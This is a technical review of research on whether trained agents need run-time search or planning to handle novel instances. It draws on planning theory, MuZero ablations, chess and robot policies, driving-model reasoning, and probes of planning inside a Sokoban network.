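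However, short rules can use features that take a lot of work to compute. The Delivery rules use the distance to the nearest package. In an empty grid, the agent can find this distance by counting rows and columns, but in a flat full of furniture it may have to search for a route first.

### Any plan or the shortest plan?

If the goal specifies the position of every block, a simple policy still works in every instance. It puts all the blocks on the table, then builds the required towers from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice.

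Finding the shortest plan is much harder. Bonet and Geffner cite earlier proofs that it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the number of blocks, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty arises when towers block each other and the planner has to choose which blocks to set aside temporarily.

Both versions of the task have the same instances, equally new to the agent, but the versions differ in how good a solution has to be. A household robot that makes two unnecessary trips to the sink has still cleared the table, so a fixed rule may be adequate for that task.

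### How much does a planner have to keep track of?

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) proposed a measure of difficulty called width to explain why planners could solve most benchmark problems in a few seconds, even though planning is NP-hard in general.

Width is easiest to understand through a search procedure called IW($k$), which represents each state as a list of facts, such as "block A is on block B". IW(1) explores outwards from the starting state, one action at a time, and keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. IW(2) also keeps states in which two facts are true together for the first time, and IW($k$) extends this to groups of up to $k$ facts.

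A problem has width at most $k$ if there is a set of combinations, each of at most $k$ facts, that leads from the start to the goal. One of the combinations must hold at the start, and any shortest way of reaching a combination must either solve the problem or extend by one action to a shortest way of reaching another combination in the set.

Clearing a block has width 1, because the planner can follow single facts: the gripper holds the top block, that block is on the table, the gripper holds the next one, and so on. Putting $x$ on $y$ has width 2, because the planner also has to keep track of $x$ being clear while it clears $y$. Delivering packages has no fixed width. The planner has to keep track of every package it has already delivered, so the width grows with the number of packages delivered, even though four rules solve the task.

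If a problem has width at most $k$ and there are $N$ possible facts, IW($k$) finds a shortest plan after expanding at most $N^k$ states. For 30 blocks, $N$ is 961. Clearing a block therefore takes at most 961 expansions, and putting one block on another takes at most about 924,000, even though the blocks can be arranged in more than $10^{35}$ ways. The guarantee holds only if the planner knows exactly what every action does. The limits on its running time also require each action to change only a few facts.

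Bonet and Geffner use general policies to explain why width is often small. Suppose a policy finds a shortest plan in every instance, and an agent could follow it by tracking combinations of at most $k$ facts. Then every instance has width at most $k$, and IW($k$) can find one of the policy's plans without being given the policy. In such domains, both a fixed policy and a small search work well, so new instances alone give little reason to expect one over the other.

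*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* reports that most benchmark domains have a width of at most 2 when the goal is a single fact. But most of the benchmarks have several goals, which planners often handle by splitting the problem into subgoals. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to learn how to split the problem and a small search to solve each part.

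### How large a network does the task require?

A trained agent can use a rule that works in every instance only if its network can represent the rule. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large a network is large enough. It covers networks that accept any number of objects, including transformers and graph neural networks, which pass information between related objects. It measures a network's size by its depth, which is the number of layers, and its breadth, which is the largest number of objects the network can relate to one another at once.

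The analysis works backwards from the goal. For example, to clear block B when A is on top of it, the planner must first clear A, then empty the gripper, then lift A. While it empties the gripper, it must not put anything on A. The largest number of conditions that the planner must protect this way while it works on the next one is $k$. In the blocks world $k$ is 1, and in Logistics, a domain about transporting goods, it is 0.

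Suppose the planner can meet the conditions one at a time in some order and still end up with a shortest plan. If that plan has $T$ steps and no relation involves more than $\beta$ objects, then a network of the following size is sufficient:

$$\text{depth} = O(T), \qquad \text{breadth} = (k+1)\,\beta$$

This network searches, because each layer computes which combinations of facts the agent could reach with one more action. So a fixed network that solves every instance may still be searching, and its depth has to grow with the length of the plan.

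The network can be much smaller if a few layers are enough to choose the right rule in each situation without trying the alternatives. Its depth then depends on how many levels of subgoals the problem has. A plan of 1,000 steps might need only about ten levels if each subgoal splits into two. Mao and colleagues found that a few layers can choose the right rule in the blocks world but not in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

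One paper sorts six domains by the size of network needed for single-fact goals. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, needs a network of fixed breadth and depth. The blocks world, Logistics and two others need a fixed breadth but a depth that grows with the number of objects. In Sokoban, both grow. When several boxes block the way, no simple rule determines which to move first.

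The researchers then trained networks on small instances and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the agent had to pick three matching objects, which requires two steps of backward reasoning. In their simplified Logistics task, it had to find a route between cities. The table shows the percentage of test instances that each network solved.

| Task and network | 10 objects or cities | 30 | 50 |
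|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, 1 layer | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Assembly3, 2 layers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Logistics, always 3 layers | 100 | 30 | 23 |
| Logistics, more layers for more cities | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both Logistics networks used three layers for ten cities. The successful one used 11 layers for 50 cities by applying the same layer more times. This gave it enough computation to follow a longer route, although it had learned nothing more about large maps.

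Clearing a block is another task that a shallow network can solve without finding a short plan, because putting blocks on the table at random eventually works. Networks with fixed and growing depth both solved every instance, but with 50 blocks the fixed-depth network took 15.7 steps on average and the growing-depth network took 3.5.

Mao and colleagues' theorems give sufficient network sizes, but they don't prove that every smaller network would fail or that training would find the right parameters. They also apply only to worlds with separate objects and actions, whereas a robot arm can grasp a cup in infinitely many slightly different ways.

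Mazes are another counterexample to the idea that new instances require search. As Mao and colleagues mention, an agent that always takes the rightmost turn will reach the exit of any maze without loops. It won't walk along any corridor more than twice. Training could exploit this rule, so Vendrov's suggestion that randomly generated mazes have no shortcut to exploit may be true of finding the shortest route, but not of getting out of these mazes.

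### A game with no known shortcut

The hash game from the 2019 discussion of mesa-optimization is at the opposite extreme. On each of ten turns, a player adds "A" or "B" to the end of a string, and a program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and it is designed so that even similar inputs produce apparently unrelated outputs. In the one-player version, the starting string is random and the player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1.

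If the outputs behave like coin flips, choosing letters blindly wins half the time. A player who calculates both possible results before the last turn wins 75% of the time. Looking two turns ahead raises this to 94%, and three turns ahead to 99.6%. No known rule beats chance without calculating the hashes, although nobody has proved that none exists. In terms of the budget model, nothing an agent learns about one starting string during training helps with the next.

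The commenter who proposed the game also described a two-player version that always starts from an empty string. That version has only one instance and 1,023 positions in which a player must move, so an agent could memorise the best move in each. Having many new starting strings rules out memorisation, but this matters so much only because similar strings have unrelated outcomes. In most kitchens, by contrast, a plate that has moved by a centimetre usually needs almost the same grasp.

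The game also meets the condition Shah thought search needed, because a player can calculate the hash of a string it has never seen as reliably as that of a familiar one. If the hash function were secret, search would not help either.

### What does Sokoban's hardness mean?

Sokoban is in between, since general rules settle only some of its moves. For example, an agent should never push a box into a corner that isn't a target, because it can't pull the box back out. Other moves depend on the whole layout. A push that looks useful may leave the agent stuck 30 moves later, whereas the blocks world has no such dead ends.

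Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. "Complete" means that Sokoban is as hard as any problem in that class, which includes every problem in NP. If some PSPACE problems have no fast algorithm, as most computer scientists believe, then no fast algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Sokoban level has a solution.

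This statement applies to the worst levels as their size grows without limit. A fixed policy may still solve most levels on a 10-by-10 grid. The statement doesn't show that search has an advantage over learned rules, because a search would also take impossibly long on the worst levels.

### When search repairs a learned policy

A direct test is to run the same trained network with and without search. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a graph neural network to estimate how good each action is. During training, these estimates guided a search for solutions, and the search results improved the estimates.

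At test time, the agent either took the action with the best estimate at every step or used the estimates to guide another search. The search, called weighted A*, repeatedly explores the state and action with the highest score:

$$f(s,a) = g(s) + 2\,Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The agent loses one point for each step. Here $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken so far, and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the network's estimate of the remaining return.

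The first test used ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, where test instances were often far larger than training ones. The table gives selected results, with 90 test instances per domain.

| Domain | Largest training instance | Largest test instance | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 blocks | 488 blocks | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | 28 objects | 833 objects | 100% | 27% |
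| Transport | 34 objects | 453 objects | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 9 × 3 grid | 34 × 28 grid | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 11 × 11 grid | 99 × 99 grid | 14% | 32% |

Search helped in only two of the ten domains, Sokoban and Floortile. In the other eight, it solved fewer instances than the policy alone, partly because large instances have so many possible actions that the search often reached its limit of one hour or 10,000 expansions.

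The other reason is more relevant to new instances. On much larger problems, the network could often still tell which action was best in the current state, but its estimates for different states were no longer comparable. The policy only has to compare actions in the current state. A search also has to decide which of many distant states to explore next, so it relies more heavily on these unreliable estimates. This is close to Shah's objection that search works in new situations only if the agent can still judge its options accurately.

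When the test levels were the same size as the training levels, adding search solved almost every level that the policy alone had failed. On 1,000 new Sokoban levels with a 10-by-10 grid and four boxes, the policy solved 681 alone and all 1,000 with search. The average time per solved level rose from 3.8 to 22.1 seconds. On the easiest difficulty level of PushWorld, a similar puzzle game with more varied shapes, search raised the number of puzzles solved from 93 to all 200. On harder, hand-designed PushWorld puzzles, which the agent had not trained on, search raised the number from 5 to 48 out of 63.

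Search during training also improved the policy when it was run without search. An earlier method with the same kind of network, trained without this search, solved 309 of the 1,000 Sokoban levels, compared with 681 here. But search has to find some solutions before the network can learn from them. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, search found none during training, and the agent solved no test puzzles.

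Aichmüller and colleagues write that no perfect general policy exists for intractable domains like Sokoban. The claim depends on unproven assumptions about computational hardness and on a limit on the policy's computation, since a policy with unlimited time could solve the whole level before every move. It also does not rule out policies that usually work.

Spanner is unusual because aiming for the shortest plan may have made training harder. Picking up every spanner along the way wastes some steps but also works in large instances. The researchers suggest that training became unstable because it kept pushing the network from this simple policy towards an optimal one that generalises less well.

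### Were neural policies the problem?

Some researchers have concluded that policies written as short programs generalise better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined this evidence and found that changing the training often removed the difference.

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, earlier neural policies drove faster than programs on their training track but crashed on new ones. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed. On one training track, the average lap slowed from 54 to 77 seconds, and 13 of 30 networks learned to complete it. Ten of those 13 also completed one new track, and nine completed another. The earlier networks had been driving too fast for unfamiliar bends, and fixing this did not require a planner.

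In Karel, a set of grid-world tasks, a network that observed the whole grid solved small mazes but scored zero on 100-by-100 ones. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network its own last action and the same limited observations as the programs, such as whether the cell ahead was clear. This simpler network got a perfect score on four of the five tasks at both sizes. On the fifth, Harvester, its score fell from 0.59 on small grids to 0.04 on large ones, though the program also failed there.

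People had already chosen a small set of observations for these networks that mattered in every instance, much like $H$ and $n$ in the blocks world. A household robot would have to extract such features from camera images. Rajabpour and colleagues recommend testing programs against networks on tasks that need a stack or a queue, two ways of storing an ordered list that can grow as long as necessary. A network would have difficulty with such tasks even if it had the right observations.

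## Do agents that plan do better on new instances?

Aichmüller and colleagues found that adding search to a trained network improved performance in Sokoban but hurt it in the blocks world. Their comparison is easy to interpret because the network stayed the same. When researchers compare a planning agent with a different agent that doesn't plan, the two usually also differ in size, training data or training time, and any of these could explain the result. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that add or remove planning and change as little else as possible.

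An agent can plan during training to find better actions for its policy to learn, or at run time to choose its next action. The 2019 argument is about agents that search at run time, so a benefit that comes only from planning during training does little to support it.

### Taking planning out of MuZero

MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, learns a policy, an estimate of future reward (the value), and a model that predicts the result of each action. Before it acts, it uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation follows promising actions through the model until it reaches an action that has not been tried at that point in the tree. The search adds the predicted result to the tree and uses its estimated value to update the estimates for the steps that led to it. After a fixed number of simulations, MuZero favours the actions that the search tried most often.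 During training, the policy learns to imitate these choices.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses of search in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, two Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

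| How the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (it looks one step ahead to work out what the policy should learn) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Planning during training therefore accounted for about 44 of the 53 points that separate the first version from the last. Planning after training added about 10 points, or 7.4 in a further comparison that left out Go. Planning after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. On most tasks, a policy that had learned from a planner kept most of its skill without the planner. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies for Sokoban and Go.

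Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents much more time to search, with up to 625 simulations per action instead of the usual 10 to 50 on most tasks. With the learned model, the largest budget lowered scores by a median of 4.7 points, possibly because small prediction errors build up over long imagined sequences. When they used the real simulator instead, which makes no such errors, extra search raised scores by a median of only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but there the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which players can't normally observe.

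Perfect predictions helped so little partly because the search also relies on the value estimates. In one test, the researchers replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those that the policy suggests. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest estimated value worked substantially worse than following the policy without search. The agent had seldom taken the unpromising actions in training, so it had learned little about their value and greatly overestimated some of them.

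### New mazes and new tasks

Most of those tests used the same kinds of instances as training. Hamrick and colleagues tested the effect of novelty more directly in Minipacman, a simplified maze game. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on new mazes, some from the same generator and some from a different one.

Searching with the learned model helped very slightly on both kinds of new maze, up to 125 simulations per action. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Scores still levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, so search made up for only part of the missing experience.

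Planning can help an agent generalise when its policy and value estimates are good enough to guide a search but not good enough to pick the right action every time. Estimates that fail in a new maze will misdirect the search too, and if they still work there, it is unclear why the agent needs to search. The Sokoban network of Aichmüller and colleagues seems to have produced estimates of this intermediate quality, since search solved the new levels of familiar size that the policy alone had failed to solve.

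Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) followed up this work in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, testing MuZero on unseen levels of Procgen's video games. They found that planning improved its performance, as did training on more levels and adding a training objective that made the agent learn more about what it observed. Together, these gave the best Procgen results of the time.

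The study also used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The same ingredients did not reliably help when the test tasks differed from the training tasks. A plausible reason is that a new Procgen level keeps the game's rules and goal, so the learned model still applies. A new robot task changes what earns reward, and the agent's model has to predict reward as well as movement.

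Both studies are now dated. They used small networks with no knowledge beyond their training tasks, and the MuZero experiments covered mostly predictable environments in which the agent could observe nearly everything. They don't settle how much planning would help a large model that already has everyday knowledge, such as what drawers are for.

### Chess without search

Chess has long been the standard example of a task that rewards search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates each legal move in a position. They used about 15 billion of these ratings, from positions in 10 million human games. To play, the network rated each legal move and chose the one with the highest rating, without considering the opponent's replies.

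The chess network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Chess games usually leave familiar positions after the opening, so it must have played well in many positions that were not in its training data. The network compares all the legal moves once, which is a minimal form of search but far from the look-ahead people mean when they say that chess requires planning. MuZero played Sokoban badly when it chose actions in much the same way. The chess network probably avoided that problem because its training data included ratings for bad moves as well as good ones.

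Search still gave other programs an advantage. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated about 2300, compared with about 2500 for AlphaZero using search and about 2700 for Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per move. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the available game points. Ratings from games against programs aren't comparable with ratings from games against people.

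The network also got its skill from search, because it learned to approximate the results Stockfish got by looking ahead in every training position. As with MuZero, planning contributed a great deal during training and less afterwards. Whether such a network also looks ahead internally is a separate question.

### Robots that name their next step

Physical Intelligence ran a similar test on π0.5, its household robot policy, which learned by imitation. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", the model first generates a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements to carry it out. This is planning only in a loose sense, because the model generates one next step without comparing it with others.

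Black and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the subtask, always in rooms that were not in the training data. The complete model did best, outperforming even a version in which a human expert chose each subtask. The second-best version had learned to predict subtasks during training but generated movements directly from the command at run time. A version that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on subtask labels, although predicting subtasks at run time also helped.

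The worst version used GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, to choose subtasks from a list of common ones. It did worse than using no run-time planner. GPT-4's training presumably covered what tidying a bedroom involves, but it did not cover what this robot could do or how its tasks usually proceed. A robot in an unfamiliar home may therefore do better with no planner than with a poorly suited one.

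### Does a robot need to imagine the future?

Some newer robot policies, called world action models, build on networks that generate video. They predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes several designs. In one, the policy generates a picture of the future and then works out which movements would produce it, so errors in the picture cause errors in the movements. In another, the policy predicts video only during training, not when the robot acts.

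A robot that must move several times a second has little time to generate images. *Fast-WAM* (2026) therefore tests whether world action models benefit from imagining the future at run time or only from having learned to predict it. It compares variants within one framework, and its own policy learns to predict future images but chooses actions without generating them. As a compromise, *iWAM* (2026) runs the video network once and passes the network's intermediate features to the part that chooses actions, without producing the future scene.

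*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park et al., 2026) measured how much image prediction helps on new instances. A robot had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. It trained with the target rotated by 45 degrees in either direction, and the test included seven other angles. In some versions, the robot could also look up a similar moment in demonstrations by a differently shaped pusher and adapt the movement to its own shape. The table gives success rates on the seven unseen angles.

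| Policy | Without looking up demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, which predicts only actions | 6.6% | 25.1% |
| World action model | 6.0% | 34.9% |
| Same model without image prediction | No gain from image prediction | 27.4% |

Image prediction helped only when the policy also had a demonstration to follow. Without one, the world action model did no better than π0.5, so predicting the next scene was not enough to work out how to reach a new angle. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit came from learning to predict images or from predicting them at run time, because the complete model did both.

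The demonstrations included the test angles, so those angles were less new than they first appear. But success at most angles had already risen considerably before the researchers added the matching demonstrations, so the policy could use examples from nearby angles. On five unseen tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the model succeeded 4.0% of the time without demonstrations and 31.5% with them. Replaying the closest demonstration from another robot succeeded 26.0% of the time, so looking up an example was responsible for most of the improvement on these tasks. Looking up an example is a search through memory, without comparing the consequences of possible actions.

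### Trying many solutions before acting

Planning can look much better when an agent is allowed to make whole attempts and discard the bad ones. A company that schedules warehouse robots, for example, can test thousands of schedules in a simulator and use only the best.

*Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies* (Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa et al., 2025) studied this on 17 tasks for teams of agents. The agents had to deliver packages in a warehouse, fight battles in StarCraft or connect points on a circuit board without crossing wires. The researchers trained each policy until it stopped improving, then gave it 30 seconds per instance and enough computing power to make 64 attempts at once.

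The best search method improved on the best single attempt by 45% on average, with improvements ranging from 9.5% to 126%. Harder tasks tended to benefit more. The strongest method, COMPASS, trains one network to behave in many different ways and then searches for the behaviour that suits the instance. It did better than drawing random attempts from an ordinary policy, searching a tree of partial solutions, or continuing to train on the instance.

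Part of this gain is what anyone would expect from having more attempts. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{64} \approx 99.9\%$$

The agent also has to recognise the successful attempt. Chalumeau and colleagues assume that it can score its attempts using the task's real reward. A household robot would need an accurate simulation of the new kitchen to do this, since it can't undo 63 failed attempts that each broke a glass. The researchers also chose the 17 tasks because existing policies did poorly on them, and they leave instances from outside the training distribution to future work. Their results are therefore good evidence for search on difficult instances but much weaker evidence for search on unfamiliar ones.

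As the number of possible solutions grows, search also needs more time or better guidance. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, prove a limit that applies to any method. Suppose the best solution is spread over $N$ effective possibilities, and the agent has gained $I$ bits of information about which one it is. Then the probability that the agent's answer is the best solution satisfies

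$$\Pr[\text{best solution}] \leq \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

To be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 8 bits of information when there are 1,024 possible solutions, and at least 17 when there are about a million. If each search step rules out half of the remaining solutions, it provides one bit, so the number of steps only roughly doubles. But if each step rules out only one solution, a thousandfold increase in possibilities can require about a thousand times as many steps. Learned rules can greatly shorten the search by directing it to informative options, so an agent may need both learned rules and search in large problems.

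Astorga and colleagues also use search to produce training data. They search for good solutions to scheduling and routing problems, then train a language model to imitate the steps that led to the best ones. The policy thus learns to do some of what search did at run time, much as in MuZero.

### A combination withheld from training

In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) at the Astera Institute designed an experiment to give an agent a reason to imagine its options. The agent is placed in a grid world with zombies that chase and hurt it, "angels" that kill zombies, and single-use blocks that can either kill a creature or break down a door. Training included zombies, angels and these blocks separately and in pairs, but never all three together.

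The test combined all three. The agent started among zombies with one block available, while the angels were shut in a room. Using the block on a zombie would leave the others free to attack. The best solution was to break the door and let the angels deal with the zombies. Search should help most with this kind of novelty, where familiar parts are combined in a new way.

Before acting, the agent played three imagined rounds of 30 steps each, keeping its memory from one round to the next. It seldom opened the angels' door in the first imagined round but soon came to prefer that door in later ones. It then usually opened the door in the real round, without any real practice at the task.

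To check that the imagined rounds affected this choice, the team changed the reward the agent received in those rounds when an angel killed a zombie. The agent, its training and the real task stayed the same.

| Imagined reward for each zombie killed by an angel | Probability of opening the angels' door |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

This is good evidence that the agent used what it had imagined. Freeing the angels still protects the agent from zombies even when it earns no direct reward, which helps explain the 61%. At −4, opening the door is clearly a bad idea in the imagined rounds, so the remaining 25% suggests that some of the preference came from training.

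The experiment shows that search can help an agent on new instances, but not that novelty alone produces search, because the researchers built the imagined rounds into the agent. They also repeatedly replaced training tasks with ones on which the agent scored better after imagining than before. Scores from the first imagined round don't show how well an agent that never plans would do, because training didn't reward the agent for doing well in that round. An agent trained to act immediately might have scored higher.

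The learned world model also limited the agent. During training, the agent practised its imagined rounds in the real simulator, and it switched to its own world model only for the main test. The percentages in the table also come from the simulator. When the agent had to rely on its own model, it chose the right door less often, even though the grid world was small and made of familiar parts. The team identifies errors in predicting the next state as an important bottleneck.

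### When a car's path does not follow its reasoning

Language models can search by writing out several options and comparing them. Developers have applied the same idea to driving, with models that describe the scene and state what the car should do before they produce a path. This gives the model a chance to work out how to handle an unusual situation, though stating a single plan is not necessarily search.

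Wagner and colleagues found that driving models that wrote out their reasoning generally did better than models that didn't on the rare scenarios in KITScenes LongTail. They scored each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Four models with written reasoning averaged between 3.13 and 5.06, while three without it averaged between 2.74 and 3.52. But the models also differ in design and training, so the reasoning may not have caused the higher scores.

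The researchers therefore removed the reasoning from the four models and left the rest as it was.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |

The differences are small, and three of the four models did slightly better without reasoning. Wagner and colleagues also made the two Alpamayo models' reasoning text increasingly random until it was nonsense, and the paths got only moderately worse. These models evidently choose most of their path without relying on that text.

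The paths often contradicted the text as well. A model might write that its lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer left, but then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. Among ten driving, robotics and general-purpose models, the least consistent carried out all its stated actions in 3% of scenarios, and the most consistent did so in 50%.

The researchers extracted the actions each model stated in its text, such as braking or steering left, and used a simple model of a car's motion to turn them into a path. For eight of the ten models, this path had a better average score than the model's original one. The two Alpamayo models, which were the best drivers of the ten, did better with their original paths.

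So written reasoning may well help with rare road scenes, but only if the model uses it. The test was fairly limited because it scored planned paths against reference paths in recorded scenes, where other road users could not respond to the car. The written reasoning also may not describe how a model reaches its decision, so removing the text does not remove any planning that happens inside the network.

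### Prey that plan and prey that act by habit

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to illustrate how varied conditions can favour creatures that work out their own responses. A more specific version of this idea is that planning was an advantage on the savanna. Mugan and MacIver (2020) tested a similar idea in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments*.

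Researchers simulated prey trying to reach safety while a predator hunted them. Some prey planned by imagining possible futures and choosing among them, while others acted by habit. The researchers varied how far the animals could see and how much vegetation or other clutter stood in the way.

Planning helped most in patchy landscapes similar to savanna, where open ground alternates with cover. There, the prey can observe the predator from a distance and choose a route out of its sight. Planning gave little advantage in open surroundings, where the prey has nowhere to hide, or in dense clutter, where it can't see far enough to plan around the predator.

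The simulation supports the claim about savannas. Planning helped where the prey had enough information to predict what would happen and several routes with very different outcomes. This explanation doesn't depend on how many new situations an animal meets, so an animal in a dense forest may see new arrangements of trees every day without benefiting from planning in the same way.

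## Do trained networks search internally?

Hamrick and colleagues and the Obelisk Team tested agents that planned because people had built planning into them. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training can produce search by itself, and researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether this is true. Some of the most detailed studies concern the games Sokoban and chess.

### Why behaviour is not enough

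In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) judged planning by behaviour. They held that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better when it has more time to think. If an agent copies a planner almost perfectly, they saw little reason to deny that it plans, however it works inside.

That is reasonable if you only want to know how well an agent will perform, but the 2019 argument is about how the agent works. A large enough collection of learned rules could pass all three tests. Even the benefit of extra time is ambiguous, because a network might just need several steps to pass information across the screen.

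*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates what each would lead to, and selects the best. For example, a driver who has memorised the way home has a plan without having searched for it.

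Three findings together would be good evidence of an internal plan:

- Researchers can read the agent's future moves from its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it runs.
- When they change those activations, the agent's moves change to match.
- More computation improves the plan itself, and not only the score.

To show that a network searches, researchers also need to find at least two candidate plans in it and a mechanism that selects between them.

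The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a very simple classifier. For each possible answer $k$, the probe multiplies the activations $g$ by a list of learned weights $w_k$ and adds up the results:

$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score $\ell_k$. A probe this simple is unlikely to compute the agent's next moves itself, so if it predicts them well, the information was probably already in the network. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can add the probe's weights for answer $k$ to the activations, $g' = g + w_k$, which raises the score for that answer. They then check whether the agent behaves as if the answer were true.

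### A Sokoban player with no built-in search

Guez and colleagues trained a network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban. DRC has no world model or search procedure, and it learned only from rewards. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and every update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The best-studied version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

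The network trained on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid, and solved 99% of unseen levels from the same generator. On levels with seven boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, although it received no new information while it waited.

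### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never.

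Each probe had just 160 parameters and used only the activations at the square in question. These probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the activations. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes had a wrong or missing arrow, but the network almost always corrected these mistakes later.

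To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then edited the activations so that they marked squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as the next step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using probes with random weights.

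| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits also changed the routes that the probes found elsewhere on the board, so they seem to have altered the agent's plan, not only its next move.

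### How the plan develops

Over the first few moves of a level, the routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, until the pieces meet. Early versions can be wrong. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where the box would have cut the agent off from another one. Within a few rounds of computation, the route changed to take that box the longer way round. In other levels, two routes initially ended at the same target, and one of them later switched to a free target.

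Bush and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation on levels where the agent starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target looks like progress, but it blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra computation. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still and compute for three steps first to solve that many. In the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end, and its plan for the first box changed once the path reached the entrance.

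This is better evidence of planning than a general improvement with extra time would be, because the time needed rose with the distance the plan had to cover.

The network also learned to give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it often walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When they made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. The plan's accuracy also improved faster during circles (0.96 points per step) than at comparable moments outside them (0.60).

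### Levels unlike any in training

In the test most relevant to novelty, Bush and colleagues tested the network on levels with boxes, targets and walls but no agent. In training, there had always been an agent on the board with a move to make. The probes still found routes forming between the boxes and the targets.

A rule that linked familiar scenes directly to moves would be unlikely to produce these routes. The network seems instead to run a procedure that starts wherever there is a box or a target. However, the evidence comes from a handful of handmade levels that the researchers inspected by eye. In some levels without an agent, the network formed a plan and later lost it completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

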